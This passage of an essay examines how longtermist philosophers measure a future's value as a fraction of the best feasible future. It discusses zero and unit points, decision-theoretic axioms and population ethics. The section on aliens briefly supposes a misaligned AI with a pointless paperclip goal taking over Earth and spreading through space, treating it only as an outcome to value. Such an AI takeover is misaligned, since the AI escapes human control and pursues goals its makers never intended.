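# Defining the best achievable future as a baseline for measuring lost value

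## What does it mean to say that a future has a tenth of the best possible value?

Some moral philosophers measure the value of a long-run future as a fraction of the value of the best future humanity could achieve. They assign one to that best future and zero to some bad or empty future, such as one in which humanity dies out, and place every other future on the resulting scale. The practice is found mostly in longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of present actions matter enormously. Longtermists use it to compare the aim of ensuring that humanity survives with the aim of improving its future if it does.

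In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill supposes that humanity has a better than 80 per cent chance of getting through this century without a catastrophe that wipes out nearly all the value of its future. He suggests that if humanity does survive, it should still expect a future less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible ones. He offers these figures as an illustration but says they are close to his own views. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), Forethought's technical supplement to the essays, gives estimates of the expected fraction that range from 1 to 50 per cent, so the tenth is uncertain.

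The figure of a tenth is based on a judgement about gambles. It cannot be a headcount, a share of the galaxies or a quantity of happiness, because MacAskill wants people who disagree about the importance of those things to be able to use it. Decision theorists developed the method for turning judgements about gambles into numbers in the first half of the twentieth century, to describe the preferences of individual people.

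### Outcomes, prospects and value functions

An outcome is one way the future could go, specified in every detail. A prospect is a set of outcomes, each with a probability, where the probabilities add up to one. For example, a 30 per cent chance of a flourishing galaxy and a 70 per cent chance of extinction is a prospect. A guaranteed outcome is also a prospect, one whose single outcome has a probability of one. A value function assigns a number to every prospect so that better prospects get higher numbers.

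To say that a future has a tenth of the best possible value, we need to know how far apart outcomes are in value, not just their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two even gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If the 5 is changed to a 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better. Numbers that show only the order of outcomes therefore can't give us a meaningful average or a meaningful tenth.

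Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to measure the distances between options using a person's preferences over gambles. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She chooses between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If she is indifferent when the chance is only 5 per cent, Bangkok is barely better than Amsterdam for her.

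*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025), the second essay of the series, applies this procedure to the future as a whole. Extinction takes the place of Amsterdam, the best feasible future takes the place of Cardiff, and any other future takes the place of Bangkok. The one change is that the essay orders prospects by how good they are, impartially considered, rather than by a traveller's preferences, which may be selfish or whimsical.

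### Four axioms

The procedure works only if the ordering is well behaved, and von Neumann and Morgenstern reduced good behaviour to four conditions, or axioms.

Completeness is the condition that, for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. It is probably the most demanding of the four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Someone might reasonably have no answer as to which is better, and entire futures differ in far more ways than that. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves call completeness a "very substantive assumption".

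Transitivity is the condition that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The usual defence is the money pump. A person who ranks A below B, B below C and C below A will trade A for B, then B for C, then pay a little to swap C for A, which leaves her with what she started with and less money. Nobody trades whole futures, so the philosopher John Broome's defence fits better here. He holds that transitivity is part of what the word "better" means. Larry Temkin, another philosopher, disagrees. In his view, the feature that matters most may change with the pair under comparison (speed for one pair of cars, safety for another, beauty for a third), so the comparisons need not be transitive.

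The gamble procedure relies directly on continuity, the axiom that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. A person who would not accept any chance of death for ten dollars seems to violate it, although, as the encyclopedia points out, the same person would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Similarly, someone might hold that no risk of extinction, however tiny, is worth taking to turn a very good future into a better one. For her, no mixture of extinction and the best feasible future is exactly as good as the very good future, so the procedure cannot assign that future a number.

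Independence is the condition that mixing two prospects with the same chance of the same third thing does not change which of them is better. People regularly violate it in a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 replaced, in both options, by a 66 per cent chance of nothing. Independence implies that this shared part should not affect which option is better, so the preferences conflict. People seem to be drawn to the certainty of the $2,400, and they may well be drawn to certainty of survival in the same way when the whole future is at stake.

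If an ordering of prospects satisfies all four axioms, then there is a value function that represents it, and the value of any prospect is the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that v can be replaced only with a·v + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. For example, the traveller's scale of 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff describes her preferences just as well if we multiply every number by four and add one, which gives 1, 4 and 5.

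### Why a fraction needs a zero

Temperature scales have the same freedom, since Fahrenheit is Celsius multiplied by 1.8 with 32 added. A day at 20 °C has twice the Celsius temperature of a day at 10 °C, but in Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees, and 68 is not twice 50. The ratio depends on where the scale happens to put its zero, which is why ProofWiki's *Scale of Measurement/Linear Interval* calls "twice as hot" meaningless on such scales.

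Ratios of differences don't depend on where the zero is. The step from 20 °C to 40 °C is twice the step from 10 °C to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the steps are 36 and 18 degrees, which is the same ratio. A claim that compares gaps in value can therefore be true or false before anyone has chosen a zero. The opening essay of the series, MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), makes such a claim about common-sense utopia, an imagined abundant, free and happy society of about a hundred billion people, on Earth or not far beyond it. It suggests that the gap between the present world and that society might be very small compared with the gap between that society and the best feasible futures.

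"A tenth as good" is a different matter and does need a zero. With two outcomes fixed, a zero point and a unit point, the fraction of value of a future X is

fraction = (v(X) − v(zero)) / (v(unit) − v(zero)).

If v becomes a·v + b, the b cancels in each subtraction and the a cancels in the division, so everyone who uses the same ordering and the same two points gets the same answer. In the same way, 20 °C and 68 °F are both a fifth of the way from the freezing point of water to its boiling point.

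Suppose a value function assigns 20 to extinction, 520 to the best feasible future and 70 to X. The fraction for X is then (70 − 20)/(520 − 20), or a tenth. The plain ratio 70/520, about 0.13, is meaningless because adding a constant to all three values would change it. If we keep the same value function but set the zero point at a bleak future in which humanity survives, with a value of 60, the fraction falls to 10/460, or about 2 per cent, even though X is no worse than before.

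Moorhouse and MacAskill stipulate that guaranteed extinction has the value 0, where extinction means that no humans remain and no morally valuable successor replaces them. They assign the value 1 to a best feasible future, roughly one as good as humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. They have to stipulate these values because the ordering of prospects does not determine a zero. The encyclopedia's entry states that an option has no absolute utility without further assumptions.

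Equal increases on the finished scale are equally valuable, so going from 10 to 20 per cent is worth as much as going from 45 to 55 or from 90 to 100. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future above 50 per cent "mostly great" and one above 90 per cent a near-best future or "eutopia", but crossing either threshold adds no extra value.

### The gamble reading

If extinction has value 0 and the best feasible future has value 1, then a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise, has value p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. So a future has value p if it is exactly as good as that gamble.

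A future worth 0.1 is therefore as good as a 10 per cent chance of eutopia, the best feasible future, and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. A future worth 0.5 is as good as an even chance of each, so eutopia is more than twice as good as any future that is worse than that gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a 60–40 gamble to show how demanding their thesis is. If most futures that seem truly wonderful are worth less than 0.6, then one should prefer a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to the guarantee of any future worth less than that.

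MacAskill's tenth is an expected value, an average over the many ways a surviving humanity might fare. Nearly every likely future could have about a tenth of the best value, or one in ten could be superb and the rest close to worthless. By the theorem these two prospects are equally good, so the figure does not distinguish them. A toy model by Moorhouse and MacAskill is closer to the second case. It treats the value of the future as the product of five independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but their product averages about 0.03. Three quarters of the futures fall below 0.034, while the best one in a thousand reaches about 0.48. If 0.48 is the ceiling, the average future achieves between 6 and 7 per cent of it. Nobody has shown that the value of the real future is a product like this, but the model shows how middling factors can produce an expected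 value below a tenth of the best.

Most people find the gamble reading hard to accept when they apply it to a concrete case. Suppose that common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, is worth a tenth of the best feasible future. Then an 11 per cent chance of the best feasible future, with an 89 per cent chance that everyone dies and nothing of value follows, is better than the certainty of that utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such judgements seem "bizarre" and that their view is not intuitively obvious.

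The oddness of preferring the gamble counts for something, because the figure of a tenth has no meaning apart from a judgement about such gambles. Someone who judges a certain utopia to be better than an 11 per cent chance of the best future is denying that the utopia has a tenth of the best possible value. But she may think the gamble is the better thing to hope for and still think it wrong to choose, for instance because nobody may take such risks with other people's lives. To separate the two judgements, we can remove the chooser and ask which prospect it would be better for some distant civilisation to face by luck. Some of the resistance to the gamble may then fade. I would guess that some of it remains for most readers, but no survey in these essays settles this.

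A future with a tenth of the best possible value could still be wonderful for everyone alive, even though a tenth sounds low. The fraction compares that future with a better one and doesn't measure how good it is for the people in it. People may be bad at making this comparison intuitively. In surveys, the amount people would pay for a charitable project often depends little on how many it would help. Moorhouse and MacAskill put little weight on this evidence, since it doesn't settle whether people ought to be more sensitive to scale.

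Risk aversion is harder to set aside. Suppose that the best feasible future contains ten times as many equally happy lives as X, and that someone cares only about happy lives. She might still want much better odds than one in ten, say 40 per cent, before risking everything for the best future. The method then gives X a value of 0.4. This number can be described as how good X is in her view, or as a mix of how good X is and how she feels about risk. Both descriptions are consistent with the axioms, and Moorhouse and MacAskill adopt the first by definition.

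### Views that do not fit, and views that do

Anyone who thinks that some prospects are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good, rejects completeness, so a value function of the form described here can't represent their view. The same is true of anyone who rejects continuity. Moorhouse and MacAskill set these views aside without calling them unreasonable, and note that the philosopher Erik Carlson has shown how certain incomplete orderings still allow measurement with meaningful ratios.

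Other people reject the idea of a good outcome altogether. They think that morality concerns duties, rights or relationships, and that it makes no sense to call one world impartially better than another. MacAskill replies that any plausible view of this kind will need some substitute for goodness, if only to explain why a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion somewhat unhappy people. The reply works for that comparison, but saying that a future has a tenth of the best possible value requires a ranking of all prospects, including gambles. A substitute that ranks the easy cases may not settle whether an 11 per cent chance of eutopia is better than a certain utopia.

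The method doesn't assume consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends wholly on the value of its outcomes. A value function ranks prospects by how good they are, and someone can accept the ranking while holding that promises, rights or special obligations to the living often forbid pursuing the highest-ranked prospects. The method doesn't require objective moral facts either. MacAskill suggests that a person who doubts them can read "the correct view" as the preferences she would have after ideal reflection.

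Among the views that do fit, the fraction varies enormously. On a linear view, attainable value is proportional to resources, so twice as many galaxies, used equally well, make a future twice as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies within reach, so an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would have one twenty-billionth of the best feasible value. On a bounded view, value cannot pass some fixed limit however many resources a civilisation has, and if the limit is low enough, a modest society may already be close to it. In an illustrative comparison, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on two bounded ones, which makes it as good as a one-in-10,000 chance of the best feasible future on the first view and a four-in-five chance on the others.

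Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, not about the facts. A person could know everything about how common-sense utopia would go and still not know whether its value is 0.0001 or 0.8. She also can't just average the two numbers, because each comes from a different value function with its own free choice of a and b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a parallel point about two travellers who have identical preferences over the three cities and every lottery between them, though one may love Cardiff while the other thinks it only the least bad of the three.

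## Which outcome should count as zero?

The ordering of prospects doesn't contain a zero point, so someone has to pick one. Suppose we have a scale on which extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. If we move the zero to an outcome with value z on that scale and leave the unit point where it is, a future with value x gets the new fraction

(x − z) / (1 − z).

The table applies this to a future with a tenth of the best feasible value. The values for a worst feasible future come from an illustration by Moorhouse and MacAskill. The values for the present world are only examples, because people disagree about whether prolonging the present would be better than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill think suffering on animal farms may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

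| Zero point | Its value when extinction is 0 | New fraction for the future at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 10% |
| The world as it is now, if slightly better than extinction | 0.05 | 5.3% |
| The world as it is now, if slightly worse than extinction | −0.05 | 14.3% |
| Worst feasible future, if good and bad have equal limits | −1 | 55% |
| Worst feasible future, if good has a limit and bad has none | −10,000 | 99.99% |

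The future is the same in every row, so the claim that it loses 90 per cent of the possible value depends on setting zero at extinction. Comparisons between shortfalls don't depend on where zero is set, because they are ratios of differences. A future at 0.1 falls 1.8 times as far short of the best as one at 0.5, and that ratio stays the same if zero moves.

### Extinction, or something close to it

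Putting extinction at zero makes the expected value of the future easier to calculate. In Forethought's technical supplement, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell approximate it as S × F, where S (Surviving) is the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future this century and F (Flourishing) is the expected fraction of value if we do. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, the product is 0.08. This works because the other 20 per cent of cases add almost nothing. Suppose we instead rescale so that a worst future moves from −1 to 0 and the best stays at 1. Surviving futures then average 0.55 and extinction scores 0.5, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.54, whereas the product alone would give 0.44.

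Sources also differ on what counts as extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill define it as leaving no morally valuable successor, while the supplement refers to the total extinction of Earth-originating life. A pandemic that killed only humans might fit neither description. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species would eventually develop a civilisation, given the hundreds of millions of years available.

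What counts as a successor to humanity depends on why we care about humanity. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines a future without human bodies in which billions of minds descended from scanned human brains run on computers. Someone who wants to preserve humanity as it is may count only beings much like us. Someone who cares about good values governing the future may accept very alien descendants if they changed for the right reasons. If animals' lives also count, an Earth with wildlife and a sterile Earth differ in value, so at most one of them can be exactly zero.

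MacAskill and Trammell also account for disasters that leave a little value behind. On many moral views, a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) would be very unlikely to have a value of exactly zero. They therefore count humanity as not having survived if an event makes it almost certain that the future's value will be within 0.1 percentage points of zero. They consider this a natural way to define an existential catastrophe precisely.

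On a linear view, however, that narrow band contains some pleasant futures. Common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001 on such a view, which is 0.01 percentage points above extinction. A hundred billion very happy people who settled permanently for that society would count as not having survived. This is consistent with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, but it is far from the ordinary meaning of survival.

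### What the rest of the universe adds

Mogensen compares only worlds that share our past and differ in whether humanity continues. A universe without life may seem a more natural zero than extinction, since it contains nobody for whom things go well or badly. But comparing our world with a lifeless one amounts to asking whether all of history has been worth it, a question Mogensen sets aside.

Setting zero at a lifeless universe also gives odd fractions if there is value elsewhere. Suppose that other civilisations contribute a million units of value whatever we do, and that humanity's best feasible future would add one. The universe would then still have 99.9999 per cent of the best feasible value if humanity went extinct. MacAskill and Trammell avoid this by defining value as the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the universe, which excludes the million units.

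This definition affects bounded views too. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe is vast, humanity can add only a tiny increment, and a bounded view is practically linear over increments that small. If the limit applies to the difference we make, common-sense utopia can come close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this second kind of view has a drawback, because it can rank one prospect above another even though the other gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value.

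If our actions affect nobody else in the universe, measuring the difference we make is the same as putting extinction at zero. It gets more complicated if aliens would use resources that we would otherwise take. Let f be the expected value of our future and f* the value of a best feasible one, both calculated as if we were alone, so that F = f/f*. Now suppose that in our absence aliens would be expected to use a fraction A of the resources we would have used. MacAskill and Trammell make three simplifying assumptions:

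- If the two civilisations meet, they split the contested resources evenly.
- Both are expected to use resources equally well.
- Value is proportional to resources.

Our presence then costs the aliens half of the contested resources, which in their hands would have been worth fA/2. MacAskill and Trammell subtract this cost from both our expected future and the best feasible one:

F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2).

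Subtracting the same amount from both futures removes a larger share of a mediocre future's value than of a superb one's, so F falls. With f = 0.1, f* = 1 and A = 0.5, the amount subtracted is 0.025, and F is 0.075/0.975, or about 7.7 per cent instead of 10. They put the chance that aliens would settle our region without us at about 50 per cent, so 0.5 isn't an extreme value for A by their own estimate.

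The formula seems to leave out our own loss of half the contested resources when we share them. In the example, we would hold three quarters of the resources and the aliens one quarter. Together we would produce 0.1, while the aliens alone would have produced 0.05, so we add 0.05. In a best feasible future, our three quarters would produce 0.75 and the aliens' quarter 0.025, so we would add 0.725. F is then 0.05/0.725, or about 6.9 per cent.

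The value of an AI takeover also depends on whether there are aliens. Suppose that an AI with no feelings and a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, takes over the Earth and spreads through space. If there are no aliens, that future is worth roughly nothing. If there are, the AI crowds some of them out and leaves the universe worse than if life on Earth had ended. In MacAskill and Trammell's accounting, the loss is the same 0.025, so the takeover's value is about −2.6 per cent of that of the best feasible future. That is well outside the near-zero band, so humanity would count as having survived, and preventing the takeover would count as work on Flourishing.

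MacAskill and Trammell want to show that Flourishing deserves more attention without relabelling the prevention of AI takeover as Flourishing. They therefore suggest treating takeover as zero when comparing the two kinds of work. Value is then the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes compared with a future in which worthless AI spreads through space.

They say that aliens still lower F on this definition, but that result is hard to derive from their assumptions. If the AI would crowd out as many aliens as we would, the 0.025 cancels. Relative to the takeover, our expected future is then worth 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.1 and the best feasible future is worth 0.975 + 0.025 = 1, so F returns to 10 per cent. Aliens lower F only if the AI would crowd out fewer of them than we would.

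The new zero also changes the value of extinction. If all life on Earth died without a takeover, aliens would inherit the contested resources. That outcome would now be worth 0.025, which is 25 times the width allowed for near-zero futures, so it would count as survival. If aliens would otherwise use a good part of our resources, extinction and a worthless takeover differ in value, so they can't both be worth zero.

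### Futures worse than extinction

On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, a future with a negative value is worse than extinction. An even gamble between the best feasible future and a future worth −1 is exactly as good as extinction. If the worst future is worth −10,000, a gamble between it and the best feasible future is better than extinction only if the chance of the worst future is less than one in 10,001.

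The near-zero band excludes only futures close to zero, so a future with astronomical amounts of suffering still counts towards F. It is a future in which humanity survived and Flourishing went badly. MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive overall, but they add in a footnote that on some moral views it could be negative in the worlds where someone has just averted a catastrophe, because those worlds are more dangerous in other ways too. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness.

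We could avoid negative fractions by setting zero at the worst feasible future, but the fractions would then depend heavily on how bad that future is. In the table, lowering the worst future's value from −1 to −10,000 raises the same mediocre future's fraction from 55 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

Health economists have long faced a similar problem when comparing treatments. They value states of health on a scale where being dead is 0 and full health is 1. In one common method, the time trade-off, an interviewer asks how many years of full health would be as good as ten years in a given state. Someone who answers "four" values the state at 0.4. But some people think that certain states, such as extreme pain with confinement to bed, are worse than being dead. They would prefer even zero years of full health to ten years in such a state, so they cannot answer the question.

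For states that people considered worse than death, a British survey of about 3,000 people in the 1990s asked respondents to compare immediate death with x years in the bad state followed by 10 − x years of full health. If the two options are equally good, and death counts as 0 and full health as 1, then xv + (10 − x) = 0, where v is the value of the state, so v = −(10 − x)/x. A person who considers five years in the state followed by five healthy years equal to death gives the state a value of −1. If the person considers the options equal when the bad period lasts only three months, the value is −9.75/0.25 = −39. Since no state can score above 1, it takes at least 39 other answers to offset a single −39 in an average.

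The researchers responded by replacing each negative answer v with v/(1 − v), which turns −39 into −0.975 and −1 into −0.5. The averages became manageable, but the new numbers no longer matched what people had said. A value of −0.5 implies that two and a half healthy years make up for five bad ones, but a respondent whose original value was −1 had required five healthy years.

Later surveys placed ten healthy years before the bad state and let people give up some or all of them, so that one question could measure states valued above or below zero. If the bad state also lasts ten years, it scores −1 for anyone willing to give up all the healthy years, however much worse they think it is. Designers of a scale for futures must also choose whether to set a floor. A floor limits how much a few extreme judgements can dominate an average, but the values then no longer match the gambles that people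 would accept.

### Extinction need not be neutral

Setting extinction at zero doesn't make it neutral. Which futures we judge better than extinction depends on what we think about adding people to the world, the subject of population ethics.

Broome argues in *Weighing Lives* that there is a single neutral level for existence. The chapter *The Neutral Level for Existence* (2004) defines it as the level of wellbeing at which adding a person is neither better nor worse than not adding her. Bykvist (2007) notes that Broome denies this has to be the level of a life that is neutral for the person living it. Another chapter, *A Life Worth Living* (2004), defines a separate neutral level for continuing to live, at which a longer life is just as good for the person as a shorter one.

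The choice of neutral level can determine whether a future counts as better or worse than extinction. Suppose a future contains a trillion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 5, and the best feasible future contains the same number with 20. If we add up the wellbeing above a neutral level c, the first future has (5 − c)/(20 − c) of the value of the best one. That is 25 per cent if c is 0 and about 6 per cent if c is 4. If c is 6, it is about −7 per cent, and extinction would be better. Broome (2000) adds that the neutral level may be very vague, in which case it may be indeterminate whether some futures are better than extinction.

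Many people find a single neutral level implausible because they think that, for a wide range of reasonably good lives, adding a person is neither good nor bad in itself. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, holds that, within certain restrictions, a world with an additional child is exactly as good as the same world without that child. Broome, in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, argues that exact equality cannot hold across a range of levels. Suppose that adding a woman with a wellbeing of 5 and adding her with a wellbeing of 6 both leave the world exactly as good as it was. The two enlarged worlds would then be equally good, even though the second is better for her and worse for nobody.

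A defender of neutrality can say instead that the worlds are neither better nor worse than each other and also not equally good. Broome replies that this makes neutrality "greedy", meaning that a neutral addition can cancel out a loss. Mogensen illustrates the point with a man whose wellbeing is 5. Neutrality implies that adding a woman with wellbeing 1 doesn't make things worse. Most people would consider it an improvement if each of them had 4 instead. So two people with 4 are not worse than the man alone with 5, although he has lost wellbeing and the only other change, adding the woman, was supposed to be neutral.

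Broome applies this to climate change, which will kill enormous numbers of people and also change how many are ever born. If neutrality is greedy, the change in population could make climate change neutral overall despite the deaths, a conclusion he finds absurd. Greedy neutrality would also prevent extinction from fixing the zero of the kind of value function described earlier. Extinction and a populous future differ hugely in population, so on this view neither would often be better than the other, nor would they be equal, and the ordering would be incomplete.

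Some people hold that miserable lives make the world worse while happy lives don't make it better. This seems to favour extinction, since any long future will include some miserable lives. Mogensen answers that this follows only if a bad thing plus a neutral thing is always bad, which people who hold this view have good reason to deny. But if neutral things can offset bad ones, they may also offset good ones. People who hold this view may therefore be unable to show that survival is better than extinction, even if the future would contain great art or knowledge.

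Extinction can also be better than a comfortable future if human achievement is what matters. Mogensen thinks it more plausible to average excellence across people than to add it up. He suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. If the same is true of humanity, a long, contented decline would lower the standard that past generations set, and it would be better to die out now. Derek Parfit reached the opposite conclusion because he thought the highest achievements matter most and would come in future centuries.

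Negative utilitarianism, on which one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering, doesn't fit the scale. No future can contain less suffering than one in which all sentient life has died out. If that outcome is the zero point and the best feasible future also contains no suffering, the two have the same value and calculating the fraction means dividing by zero. If the best feasible future contains a little suffering, it lies below the zero point and worse futures score higher, so a future with a hundred times as much suffering scores 100 and the best one scores 1.

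## Which outcome should count as one hundred per cent?

If extinction is worth zero, we still need to define one hundred per cent before we can call any future a tenth as good as the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill set it at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Earlier writers also compared futures with what humanity could have achieved, but mostly to decide which events count as catastrophes, and they could do that without defining one hundred per cent exactly.

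### Technological maturity

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity may go extinct early, survive without ever reaching technological maturity, reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach maturity with good prospects and later ruin them. He defines technological maturity as having capabilities that allow economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A civilisation doesn't have to use every such capability, as long as it could quickly develop and deploy them.

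Maturity in this sense is the upper limit of what a civilisation can do, and a civilisation that reaches it may still create almost nothing of value. Bostrom's example is a world where machines without conscious experience replace biological minds, leaving enormous wealth and nobody to enjoy it. He calls such cases flawed realisations. A flaw is "dismal" if it lets humanity realise only a small part of the value otherwise possible.

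Bostrom's definition of a flawed realisation already refers to a fraction of value, but he doesn't say how small a small part is. He also says that a civilisation that ends with the heat death of the universe has succeeded if it realised "a reasonably large part" of its potential. A future with a tenth of the best possible value could count as either a small part or a reasonably large one. If a tenth is a small part, then MacAskill's illustrative figures imply that the average surviving future is about as bad as an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Trammell use a much narrower near-zero band, so they would count a future at 2 per cent as survival, while Bostrom would probably call it a flawed realisation.

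Bostrom accepts that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative. We can recognise extinction and stagnation from the facts alone, but to call a mature civilisation flawed we need a view about what is valuable. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie who grants humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a dismally flawed future that they mistook for the best. So we can't define the best achievable future as whatever people would unanimously choose.

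Bostrom's closest description of one hundred per cent is a civilisation that eventually obtains most of the cosmic resources it could reach and uses them near-optimally. He adds up value over the whole future, so a delay of several million years hardly matters. His practical rule, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. This rule alone gives no reason to prefer a future at 90 per cent to one at 40 if both are OK.

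### Expected value and potential

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of most expected value. According to the blog post *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, they began by equating existential catastrophe with extinction. That leaves out futures in which humanity suffers indefinitely, and disasters that leave humanity a tiny chance of escape.

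The case of a tiny chance of recovery explains the turn to expected value. Suppose that a disaster reduces humanity to a remnant with a one-in-a-thousand chance of recovery. If an existential catastrophe has to destroy our prospects permanently, we can't say whether one has happened until the remnant recovers or fails. On the expected-value definition, it happened when our chances fell that far. If the remnant then recovers, there will have been an existential catastrophe after which humanity did fine, which sounds odd but may be acceptable.

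We can apply this definition without knowing what the best possible future is. Suppose the future has an expected value of 0.08 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, and some event cuts it to 0.03. The event destroys most of the expected value, and that stays true if we multiply every value by ten. We still need a zero point, because "most" is a proportion. If we instead set zero at a worst feasible future that is as bad as the best one is good, and keep the best at 1, the same event lowers the expected value from 0.54 to 0.515, a loss of about 5 per cent.

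The definition also measures each loss against the value expected at the time. If one event destroys 40 per cent of the expected value and a later event destroys 40 per cent of what remains, neither counts as an existential catastrophe, though together they destroy 64 per cent of the original expected value.

Existential hope is the parallel idea, the chance of something extremely good happening. *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause?* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) gives the example of achieving governance more focused on the long term. The definition doesn't mention a ceiling, but the room for hope depends on one. Someone who expects 0.08 can hope for a tenfold improvement, but someone who already expects 0.8 can't hope for much more.

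In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which he explains in terms of the set of futures that remain open to us. He deliberately does not specify how that set determines the value of our potential. It could be the value of the best future still open, or the expected value if humanity followed the best possible policy from now on. These measures can differ greatly if an event leaves the best future possible but makes it a thousand times less likely, whatever anyone does. We would have lost nothing by the first measure, but perhaps nearly everything by the second.

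Greaves (2024), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys these definitions and asks what kind of probabilities they should use. She favours a method called imaging. If we learned that a nuclear war had happened, we would lower our hopes partly because we would realise that the world was more dangerous than we had thought. Imaging excludes this effect by moving the probability of each possible world to the most similar world in which the war happens, so that we attribute to the war only what it would change. Greaves also suggests, without claiming a conclusive argument, that loss of potential is equivalent to loss of expected value on the best understanding of "potential". If she is right, we can't use the word to define a maximum that is independent of our expectations.

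Ord's later essay *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory* (2023) also measures value without a ceiling. He draws the future as a curve of value over time, with the total value as the area under it, and compares ways of changing the curve, such as raising or lengthening it. He measures each change against the curve humanity would otherwise follow, so we can say that one future is twice as good as the default without knowing how high the curve could go.

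### A percentile instead of a maximum

Moorhouse and MacAskill need a ceiling because they want to know how much of the achievable value humanity is likely to miss if it survives. If we drew 10,000 futures at random, using a well-informed observer's probabilities, and ranked them from worst to best, on average one would be at or above the 99.99th percentile. We only need the ordering of futures to find that percentile, and we can then give the future there a value of 1.

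Their wording is slightly looser. They define a best feasible future as any future at least as good as the 99.99th percentile, and they give all such futures a value of 1. Taken literally, this assigns the same number to futures that may differ greatly in value. It makes more sense to assign 1 only to the future at that percentile, so that anything better scores more than 1. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the essays does this, and a footnote by MacAskill and Trammell confirms that 1 is not an upper bound. They do treat 100 per cent as the ceiling for Flourishing, the expected fraction of value if humanity survives. That is reasonable as long as nobody can raise the average future to the level of a one-in-10,000 future.

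The best possible future may not work as the baseline. It may not exist, if every future could be improved on, and even if it does, humanity may have no realistic way of reaching it. MacAskill and Moorhouse write "eutopia" because "utopia" suggests something perfect, unique or unattainable, and defining the baseline as a percentile fits that preference.

A maximum can also depend entirely on one remote possibility. In their five-factor toy model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The maximum is 1 and the average future is worth about 0.031, or 3 per cent of the maximum. If there were also a one-in-a-million chance of a future worth 1,000, perhaps because physics allows far more than we think, the average would barely change, but it would be only 0.003 per cent of the new maximum. As a share of the 99.99th percentile, the average would stay at about 5 per cent.

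However, the percentile excludes only possibilities less likely than one in 10,000. If the exotic future has a one-in-a-thousand chance, it is itself the 99.99th percentile, so the unit point jumps from 0.64 to 1,000 and the average future falls to 0.1 per cent. I doubt that anyone can confidently tell a one-in-a-thousand chance of exotic physics from a one-in-a-million chance, yet the choice between them changes the answer by a factor of about fifty.

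### How much depends on the number 99.99

The percentile itself seems to have drawn little published criticism, although MacAskill reposted the whole supplement in April 2026 for a themed week on the Effective Altruism Forum. The five-factor model gives us a way to test it. The chance that the product of the five factors exceeds some value x is

1 − x(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = ln(1/x).

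Setting this chance to 0.0001 and solving for x gives the 99.99th percentile, about 0.64. We can find other percentiles the same way. The last column of the table gives the chance of a mostly-great future, one worth more than half of the unit point.

| Unit point | Its value in the model | Average future as a fraction of it | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 3.1% | 0.08% |
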